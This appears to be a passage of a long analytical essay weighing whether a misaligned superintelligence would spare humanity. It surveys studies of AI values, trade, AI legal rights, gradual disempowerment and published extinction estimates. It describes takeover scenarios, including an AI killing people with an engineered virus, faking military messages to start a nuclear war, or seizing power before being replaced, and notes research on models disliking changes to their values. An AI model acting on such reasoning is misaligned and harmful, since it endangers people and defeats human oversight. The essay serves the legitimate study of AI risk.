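People would be less capable than a superintelligence, so it helps to know how current models treat creatures less capable than people. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models several tests that psychologists had already given to people. In one, two boats are sinking and only one can be rescued. The models nearly always saved one human over a group of dogs or pigs, even a hundred of them, and they favoured humans more strongly than human adults or children did.

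In another test, people and models judged whether a human or a chimpanzee should get a single dose of medicine. They were told how mentally capable each one was and that both could suffer equally. People favoured the human in every version. When the two were equally capable, all the models were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven models favoured it and the other two were neutral. Nearly all the models also favoured a more capable human over a less capable one, much more strongly than people did.

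A superintelligence that kept this habit would rank people below itself and other advanced AIs, but it could still give them some weight. The models had only one dose of medicine for two patients, whereas an AI with the Sun's energy could easily save both. Jotautaitė and colleagues also warn that the test drew attention to mental ability, and that the models might have favoured some irrelevant trait if the question had emphasised it instead.

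The same researchers also found a pattern more like the engineer and the anthill. They showed a larger group of models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models identified 86% as discriminating against animals but classified only 34% as morally wrong. The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied with 59.4% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. The models had apparently learned the common human rule that an animal's treatment depends on what people use it for. A superintelligence that applied this rule to people would treat them well only if it saw them as more like pets than livestock.

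All of this evidence is about what models write. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) notes that the usual tests of models' attitudes to animals do not show whether the models act on those attitudes when they have tools.

### Whether trained values last

Developers could try to train an AI to care about weaker beings, but that care would have to last through all its later training. Concern for animals is a convenient test case because companies put little effort into training AIs to have it, so researchers can see the effect of adding it.

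Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while a version trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. The comparison was uneven, since the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. More importantly, the first model's advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals.

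The effect of later training depends heavily on its kind. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a similar compassionate model that scored 60.2% on a newer version of the test. It scored 35.7% after training on general helpfulness and 65.2% after training on programming, though the second change was not statistically significant. They suggest that programming interferes less because it has little in common with moral conversation. This result may not carry over to the most capable agents, which developers train heavily on programming but largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and gets rewards. In this study, that method did more damage with less than a third of the data. On the full multilingual test, the model scored 30.3% after reinforcement learning on programming and 15.4% after reinforcement learning on helpfulness.

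A model's values may last longer if developers teach them earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares models that learned their values at different stages, some from the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers then trained all the models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Every model's values weakened, but they remained stronger in the models that had learned them from the start. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the original safety training largely restored the values.

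These experiments suggest that developers can add, lose and restore care for others, at least in today's models. Soares's "almost as hard" therefore seems somewhat pessimistic as long as people control the training. But the experiments leave open his point about what happens once an AI is revising its own values and nobody is there to mix the old examples back in.

### What the tests can say about far stronger systems

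Human survival could depend on care that makes up as little as a billionth of an AI's concerns, and no current test comes close to measuring care that slight. Researchers could ask a model whether it would give up a billionth of everything it wanted so that people could live. It would almost certainly answer yes, but it gives up nothing by answering, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't work harder for the outcomes they say they prefer. In a more informative experiment, the model could spare someone only by giving up a small part of a task it was trying to finish, and researchers would vary how much it had to give up.

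Researchers could also test for substitution directly. They could ask models to choose between leaving a group of people as they are and replacing them with happier, more grateful copies. They could also give an agent a task in which it could please its users more easily by replacing them with simulated ones. If models already preferred the copies, that would strongly support Soares's view. Consistent refusal would support Christiano's view less strongly, because a superintelligence could make copies far more tempting than any researchers could describe in a test.

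Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed, and found that larger models disliked the bigger reversals more than smaller models did. This may be their most important result for later systems. They do not claim that current models resist retraining, but if the pattern continued, an AI might protect whatever values it had when it became powerful enough to stop people from changing them. An AI that cared slightly about people at that point would have a reason to go on caring, but one that cared only about something similar to people would protect that preference just as firmly.

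## Whether people would have anything to offer

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if they were useful to it. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing people want and couldn't defend it if they did. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that people don't trade with ants but disputes this explanation. She thinks ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, looking for leaks in walls, chasing pests off crops, or just leaving a kitchen when asked. People can't get any of this by force, since all they can do is kill the ants and take back the crumbs.

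Grace estimates the cost of one such job. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs around $3, and Grace raises the wage to $5 in case the ants need a reason to give up foraging. In return, they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Meat ants take perhaps three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), which is about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the cafeteria's customers drop less than 50 grams of crumbs. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so $5 would pay for less than nine minutes of their time.

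Grace concludes that the deal fails because people can't communicate with ants. Nobody can tell the ants what to do or that food will follow if they do it, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could explain both things to people. It would not have to share its most advanced ideas, since even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful message. Unlike the dam builders in Hawking's example, who can't ask the ants to leave, an indifferent AI that wanted a valley might find it easier to ask people to leave than to kill them. But they would need somewhere to go, and an AI that was expanding across the planet would eventually want that place too.

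By her figures, the colony eats about forty times the weight of the crumbs it clears away, so the bargain makes sense only because sugar is cheap. If sugar cost ten times as much, feeding the colony would cost $30 a day, and the cafeteria would do better to pay a person for half an hour. Grace accepts that people may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, although she expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

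### Useful animals that people do not bargain with

Some critics of Grace's argument point out that people can communicate with dogs and horses fairly well and still don't bargain with them. A sheepdog understands commands and rewards, but its owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. A dog that stars in a successful film gets treats but no share of the profits. When an animal is unsuited to a job, people breed one that suits it better, as they did when they turned wolves into dogs. Beekeepers move hives wherever they like, take the honey and leave cheaper syrup in its place.

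These cases are good evidence that being useful doesn't give a creature bargaining power. People could do more than a dog to protect themselves, because they can understand a long agreement and stop working if the other side breaks it. But a strike hurts an employer only as much as replacing the strikers would, and an AI could design machines for the job much faster than people can breed dogs.

Still, dogs and bees are alive in very large numbers. If an AI kept people as people keep bees, humanity would be disempowered but not extinct, and its survival would depend on staying useful to the AI.

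### What comparative advantage guarantees

A worker who is worse than everyone else at everything can still be worth trading with, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does.

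| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours for 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours for 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Sylvania makes only hot dogs and takes 45 hours to make 45. Freedonia takes 16 hours to make 60 buns and 9 hours to make 15 hot dogs. They swap 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, so each has 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania has saved five.

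Both countries gain from trade because they give up different amounts to make the same thing. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. If Freedonia trades 2 buns for each of Sylvania's hot dogs, it gives up fewer buns than if it made the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time. Both would still gain if Freedonia were a million times faster at everything, as long as the two ratios differed.

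The theorem only compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it doesn't show that there will always be work for humans, however capable AI becomes, as some people conclude. Freedonia saves one hour in 26 by trading, but if it could easily take Sylvania's farmland and save two, it would do better to take the land. European settlers in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale, and both sides gained from many of those deals, but the settlers still took most of the land. As Yudkowsky puts it, the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

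### When a worker costs more than the work is worth

The theorem also assumes that the workers go on existing. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, and that work was still worth something. But a horse needs hay, pasture and a stable, and once a lorry could do the job for less, the horse's work no longer paid for its upkeep. The number of working horses collapsed in countries that adopted cars and tractors, and many horses went to slaughter. Most of the horses left in rich countries are there because people enjoy riding, racing or keeping them, which is closer to slight care than to trade.

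The condition for people to survive through trade alone is therefore stricter than the condition for trade to benefit both sides. Let $m$ be the most an AI would pay for what a person produces in a day, and $r$ what it could gain by using that person's land, energy and food supply for something else. If the AI is indifferent and can take those resources freely, it will keep the person only if

$$m > r$$

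$m$ can't be higher than the price of the cheapest substitute. Yudkowsky's example is the French billionaire Arnault, who might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from a biscuit but won't pay $77 if another shop sells the same biscuit for less. Human work could be extremely useful to an AI and still have a low $m$, because a machine could do the same work for almost nothing.

The value of $r$ is easier to estimate. Growing one person's food takes about 10,000 watts of light. Solar panels that turned a third of that light into electricity could run a few powerful AI chips continuously. An AI that had the chips would keep a person only if the person's work was worth more than what the chips could do, and a superintelligence could probably get far more out of the chips.

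The result changes if the AI has plenty of electricity but too few chips. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use this possibility to argue that human work could keep its value for a long time. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It can copy itself, so it is never short of time, but each copy needs a chip, and using chips to steer repair robots leaves fewer for finding primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI might hire them to look after its computers and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. The AI would still have reason to hire people if it became more intelligent, because there are infinitely many primes and more chips would always help to find them.

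If the AI is short of energy instead, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They think a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That would lower $r$ but bring back the problem of waste heat.

A shortage of chips seems most likely early in an industrial expansion, since chips are much harder to make than solar panels. But the AI would be working to end the shortage, and could also design repair robots that ran on simpler chips. Human labour may therefore be worth keeping for some years after AI becomes better at everything. It seems much less likely to be worth keeping once the AI has covered the available land with machines and every extra watt or square metre has to be taken from another use.

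### Whether legal rights for AI could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to change the law so that both sides benefit from peace. An AI system is currently its developer's property, and the developer can delete or retrain it at any time. A misaligned AI that understood this would expect to lose everything it wanted, so threats of further punishment would not deter it from rebelling. People who expected a rebellion would have a reason to act first.

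They model this as a game between two players, people and AI. Each can attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. In each cell of the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

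The payoffs assume that a successful attacker gets to use the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what there is to win, that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein also assume that the AI is moderately powerful, with a real chance of defeating humanity but also a real chance of losing.

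A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right takes value from people and gives it to the AI, so the AI would expect people to revoke it when it became burdensome. For some payoffs, no version of the right could work. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting it at all.

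"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce such deals because each would be small. In the paper's model, each deal gives both sides a payoff of only 3, but they can keep making deals, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

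Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more deals were necessary. This is too optimistic. If each deal is worth a fraction $d$ less than the one before, the value of trading forever is

$$3 + 3(1-d) + 3(1-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{d}$$

This is more than 5,000 only if $d$ is below 0.06%. With one deal a week, that is a discount rate of about 3% a year, and at any higher rate no number of deals would be enough. The discount also has to include the chance that trade will end because the AI no longer needs people. Even without discounting, weekly deals would take 32 years to match the gain from an attack. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers only for illustration, but whatever the numbers, trade has to stay valuable long enough to outweigh what an attacker could seize. The model also fixes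 the gain from an attack at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, though a richer world would be more tempting to seize.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, they may still attack each other, because neither wants to be the only one that holds back. Salib and Goldstein think giving the AI legal rights could help by showing it that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these cases had roughly equal abilities and no prospect of outgrowing their need for each other.

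The risk of losing a war also gives the AI a reason to compromise. If fighting people for their resources would cost the AI $f$, spread over the days it expects to use them, the condition for keeping people becomes

$$m + f > r$$

In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of everything. Each can expect only 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. People could gain from such a deal even if they were much weaker. An AI with a 99.9% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 0.1% of everything could expect about 99.8%, so it would do better to concede up to 0.2% than to fight. That is far more than the billionth or so that a patient AI would give up by leaving Earth habitable. But the agreement would be hard to sustain, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep its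 side once people could no longer do any damage.

Property could bring that moment closer, because an AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research that made it more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They add that fines could deter an AI with property, because it would have something to lose. They accept the remaining danger because in their model war is practically certain without rights. That is a reason to consider rights for an AI that people can no longer reliably control, but the case is much weaker for one that people can still switch off. Of an AI that could easily defeat humanity and needed nothing from it, they write, "We are dead either way." The ant argument is about this kind of AI, so legal rights could help only before an AI reached that point.

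Other proposals differ over whether people should keep the power to switch an AI off. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computers they need to exist. This would remove one motive for rebellion, but also people's simplest way to stop an AI that rebelled anyway. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights and an off-switch are compatible, because courts already balance one party's rights against another's and can require a fair procedure before anyone loses them. That seems safer, although an AI that feared the outcome might rebel before the hearing.

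### What happens when institutions no longer need people

People could also lose control of their future without a war or a broken contract. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxes, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without force, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and let them vote.

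AI could remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains customers, and competitors that refuse may go bankrupt. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process. This could happen without any AI planning to seize power, even if every AI obeyed its owner.

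Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford to live. To see how the second could happen, suppose people and AI businesses start with equal incomes, and the businesses' income doubles every year while people's stays the same. After ten years, people receive about 0.1% of total income. If the price of land rose in line with total income, it would be about 500 times higher, and a family that didn't own its home or farm would have little chance of keeping it.

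This is a serious problem for the hope of peace through trade, because the AI businesses in the example have honoured every contract. The property rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs could speed up the process by letting AIs keep what they earn.

Owning property would protect some people. In the example, a family that owned farmland would become very rich. If everyone owned a share of the land and the AI companies, everyone could benefit from the growth. But owners depend on courts and police to defend their property, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would keep serving people once it no longer needed them.

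Existing institutions support many people whose work they don't need. Rich countries pay pensions to the old and educate severely disabled children, partly because voters care about their relatives and expect to grow old themselves. Oil states are a closer comparison, since a government with large oil revenues needs little tax from its citizens. Norway has used its oil money largely for the public, while in Equatorial Guinea a small elite has kept most of it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can last after a government comes to depend less on its citizens, even though that dependence helped create them. But even an oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and a state that used AI for all these jobs would not have that limit.

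*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because a slow process gives people time to notice that they are losing their jobs and to vote for higher taxes on AI, wider ownership of it or limits on its use while the state still needs them. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems easier to prevent than a sudden takeover, but only if people act before they lose most of their influence.

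### Whether someone else might pay for people's survival

Even if people had nothing left to offer, somebody else might reward an AI for sparing them. This idea has three main versions.

In the simplest case, an AI that spread through space might eventually meet alien civilisations, some of which might want to meet people, study them or reward whoever had treated them well. Keeping people alive, or at least storing scans of their brains, would take so little of the AI's resources that even a small chance of getting something in return could make it worthwhile.

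In a second version, the two sides never meet or communicate. Imagine two people who can't communicate but know exactly how the other thinks. Each might do the other a favour because they can work out that the other is reasoning the same way and will return it. Now imagine that a civilisation too far away to exchange messages with Earth has built an AI that does what its makers want. The civilisation has resources to spare and would like other civilisations to survive. It could decide to use some of its resources for the goals of distant misaligned AIs, but only those it predicts would spare their makers. If a misaligned AI on Earth predicted this, it might spare people as its side of the bargain. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side causes the other to do anything.

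In the third version, the AI can't be sure that its world is real. Someone might be running a simulation to see how it treats people once it seems to have won, and might reward it for sparing them. Let $q$ be the chance that it is in such a test, $g$ the reward and $c$ the cost of sparing people, with $g$ and $c$ as shares of everything it could otherwise have. Then it should spare them if, roughly,

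$$q \times g > c$$

If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources and the reward is a thousandth, a one-in-a-million chance of being in a test is enough to offset that use. The argument applies even to an AI that is strictly indifferent to people, because it depends only on the AI's existing goals.

Soares doubts that people can rely on any of this. Clever reasoning about decisions does not by itself entitle people to a share of the future, because somebody must still have the resources and choose to use them for people. In the second version, that somebody is a civilisation that solved alignment. If very few civilisations do, each would have to compensate an enormous number of misaligned AIs. Sparing people would take few resources, which helps. A civilisation that gave up a thousandth of its resources could give a billionth to each of a million AIs. But that would not be enough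 if failures outnumbered successes by much more than a million to one, and nobody knows the ratio.

Payers would also have other uses for their resources. Yudkowsky observes that if Arnault bought random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things to buy. Civilisations like humanity would have a more specific reason to help people, but strangers might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Some might even offer an AI resources to get rid of people, and whoever ran a simulation might reward ruthlessness as easily as mercy. An AI that considered all these possibilities might find that they largely cancelled out.

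Even if someone successfully bargained with the AI to protect people, it would protect them only in the way that party cared about. Aliens who were curious about humanity might be satisfied with a few stored scans of people, and the AI would then have no reason to keep eight billion people alive for them.

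## How a struggle for power changes the odds, and the published estimates

An AI that had already won could spare people while giving up very little, but one still fighting for power might have to give up much more. If killing people made victory more likely, sparing them would lower the AI's chance of getting everything it hoped to win, and slight care for them would hardly affect its decision. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that a tiny motivation to keep people alive could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion but would do little to prevent deaths from the takeover itself. Preventing those deaths would probably require people's survival to be one of the AI's main aims.

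### Killing people to win or to stay in power

People could threaten an AI only a little more capable than humanity by launching missiles, sabotaging its data centres or building a competing AI. One critic in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thinks an AI killing people to remove this threat is by far the most plausible route to total or near-total extinction. Once the AI had enough robots to manage without human workers, releasing a deadly engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much less dependent on how people reacted.

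After a takeover, an AI might still be in danger from a rival AI that people built. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt to build a rival. The researcher Carl Shulman replies that monitoring would take few resources, because several superintelligent guards for every living person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body. Shulman seems right about an AI with a large industry behind it. But the AI would have to build the guards first, and people would be most dangerous to it before then.

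Greenblatt doubts that mass killing would usually be the best way to take over. Coups kill surprisingly few people, often because the plotters do better that way. His critics answer that plotters want a population to rule and fear sanctions if they massacre it, whereas an AI would need neither subjects nor trading partners. That is a good objection to the comparison with coups. Greenblatt also argues, independently of that comparison, that an AI slowly gaining influence would provoke a much stronger response if it started killing people, and that it might need human allies for a while. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how a takeover might happen, the AI kills people only at the end, when killing them hardly affects its chances of success. So mass killing would be most useful to an AI that no longer needed people's work but was still threatened by their weapons.

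Even then, killing more people might not help. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people instead of 30% would make an AI any more likely to win. Another participant fears an AI might start a nuclear war by faking military messages. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, so a takeover could be the worst disaster in history without coming close to human extinction.

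### When AIs compete with each other

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gives two other causes that he considers more likely than indifference. A weak AI might kill people to win, or an AI might have a preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks the case most like Hawking's anthill, in which an AI doesn't care about people and kills them incidentally for their resources, is possible but the least likely of the four.

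In a race between AIs, even a few days can matter. Suppose two equal AIs are each doubling their industry every month, and one gains three days by ignoring the harm to people. Its industry will be about 7% larger than its rival's ($2^{3/30} \approx 1.07$). If they divide the Solar System in proportion to their industry, it gets 51.7% instead of 50%. The extra 1.7% is 17 million times a billionth of the total, so an AI that would have given up a billionth to spare people might not give up the three days.

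Soares replies that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would soon be secure enough to show restraint, and whether people lived would depend on whether it cared about them. Another participant in the debate thinks there may well be several competing AIs, but that they would probably cooperate against people. European colonial powers constantly fought each other, but this did not save the people they colonised.

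Competition could also make an AI act too early. If another AI might seize power next month, a risky and violent plan today can look better than a safe plan next year. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is in a similar position. One respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, argues that such an AI might attempt a takeover even with a poor chance of success, and would need violence or the threat of it. An AI that had escaped its developer's control could wait until it was strong enough to win peacefully.

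### Why a weaker AI could be deadlier during a takeover

Let $p$ be an AI's chance of winning if it spares people, $k$ its chance if it kills most of them, and $w$ the value it places on their survival as a share of what it would gain by winning. Roughly speaking, it will kill them if

$$k - p > w$$

Suppose $w$ is one millionth. If killing people would raise a weak AI's chance of winning from 60% to 70%, the gain would outweigh its care for them by a factor of 100,000. A much stronger AI would win either way. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. For an AI in that position, killing people would raise its chance of success by less than a billionth, so the same slight care would outweigh the gain by a factor of at least 1,000.

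Weak AIs have other reasons to be violent. Christiano suggests that they might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats. Greenblatt adds that failed takeovers could kill many people before any AI succeeded, and that the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

Stronger AIs aren't always less dangerous, though. A very weak AI can't kill many people, and violence could lower its chance of winning by uniting people against it. An AI strong enough to win without bloodshed is safer only if it has some reason to keep people alive afterwards. Otherwise, people survive the takeover but die in the industrial expansion that follows.

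### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate for Redwood Research assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, so it doesn't cover how likely a takeover is. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He counts an outcome as extinction only if every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will so drastically that they would consider it about as bad as dying.

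He starts with industrial expansion, combining his 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to spare people, from care or from trade, with his 20% chance that impatience, competition or some other obstacle makes it insufficient:

$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

He rounds this to a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to about 15%, which raises the result to 72%. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

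The AIs might also want people dead, or want something for them that amounted to death. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that thought its values through would probably come to care about something less specific than what happens to the people alive at the time. He gives this scenario an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

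The last cause is the takeover itself. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that all the causes together kill about 35% of people on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

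$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, from a nearly bloodless takeover to extinction, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity dying is the most likely result.

### Which inputs move the result most

Greenblatt doesn't give a formula, but it is possible to construct a rough one. He thinks everyone would die if the AIs had all the power and no motivation to spare people, and his 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion equals the 15% chance that they have no such motivation. If $s$ is the chance that they have at least a small one, $a$ the chance of extinction from active motives and $t$ the chance of extinction from the takeover, and the causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

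$$1 - s(1-a)(1-t)$$

With Greenblatt's figures this gives 22%, slightly less than simple addition.

| Change to Greenblatt's figures | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Active motives: 8% instead of 4% | 26% |
| Takeover itself: 10% instead of 5% | 27% |
| Takeover itself: 20% instead of 5% | 35% |
| Motivation to spare people: 50% instead of 85% | 54% |
| Motivation to spare people: 35% instead of 85% | 68% |

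The motivation to spare people matters most by far, and much of Greenblatt's 85% seems to come from trade instead of kindness. In the later discussion of his notes for Redwood Research, he put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spare them at about 35%. He gave about 75% to the chance that aliens or distant civilisations would offer enough to make sparing people worthwhile, provided that the AIs cared about such offers and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost exactly his original figure. Accepting his 35% but expecting nothing from trade gives the last row of the table, a 68% chance of extinction. Trade with unknown civilisations is probably the most speculative part of the argument, so 25% looks too low.

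Greenblatt had become somewhat more pessimistic by then. He put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

Expected deaths depend much more on how violent the takeover is. By Greenblatt's figures, an average person has about a 70% chance of surviving the industrial expansion and a 75% chance of surviving the takeover. If active motives kill about 6% of people on average, multiplying the three survival rates gives 49%, which matches his total. If the takeover killed half of humanity instead of a quarter, expected deaths would rise from about 51% of humanity to about 67%. If it killed only 5%, they would fall to about 37%. What AIs care about is therefore the main thing to study for predicting whether humanity will survive, but predicting how many people will die also requires studying how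 AIs might seize power.

### Estimates that disagree

In a comment on the notes for Redwood Research, the sceptical reader who gave only a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with enough care for people adds 1% for trade with other versions of humanity that solved alignment and 5 to 10% for trade with aliens. The reader puts the total for all routes to survival at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing the formula's 85% with that range, and changing nothing else, turns Greenblatt's moderately hopeful estimate into an 86 to 91% chance of extinction.

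John Clark Levin reaches a similarly high number of deaths by a different argument. In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to avoid killing everyone while taking power, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident.

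He also argues that societies tend to withstand damage up to a point and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill only some of the passengers.

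This argument is good for an AI with a narrow lead, because surviving people would remain a threat to it. It is weaker for an AI with overwhelming power, which could stop people from resisting without killing them all. Many disasters in history have also stopped short of killing everyone. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population, although no intelligent enemy was directing it.

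Levin also objects that a rogue AI might not behave rationally. When today's systems defy people, he says, they have often slipped into a hallucinating or consciously malicious persona. An AI in that state might not work out that sparing people would mean giving up only a few galaxies. Greenblatt's estimate makes some allowance for mistakes, but most of the argument that an AI would spare people because it would give up so little assumes that the AI weighs the trade-off sensibly.

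Levin's main estimates include the possibility that no takeover happens. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or only a tiny fraction of people survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He estimates that about 89% of people would die if there were a takeover. That figure seems to come from the first two outcomes, which have a combined chance of 37%. If nearly everyone dies in the first and an average of half of humanity dies in the second, the expected share of people killed is (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%.

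That calculation leaves out bloodless takeovers. If 10 percentage points of the 63% were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the share would fall to 33 out of 47, or 70%. So part of Levin's disagreement with Greenblatt may be about which outcomes count as takeovers.

Christiano's estimate is closer to Greenblatt's. He wrote in a comment on Soares's essay that a takeover had about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths. In the same discussion, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later revised it to about 20%. Such a large change in one person's estimate suggests that a difference like that between 25% and 35% means little.

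The December 2025 polls in *Quick polls on AGI doom* instead covered the risk if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not it takes over. The median answers were 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. Only 12 people answered the question about catastrophe, and the last three polls had five to seven responses each. The polls are too small to show what any wider group believes.

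Most of the figures in the news are also overall risks. In September 2026, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that by November Christiano was saying the risk of a takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that in a lecture that month, Christiano saw maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop people living normally, because they were "dead or enslaved" or had suffered collateral damage. Nobody can work out a risk of extinction from the 20%, because it combines outcomes in which people die with outcomes in which they survive under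 an AI's control.

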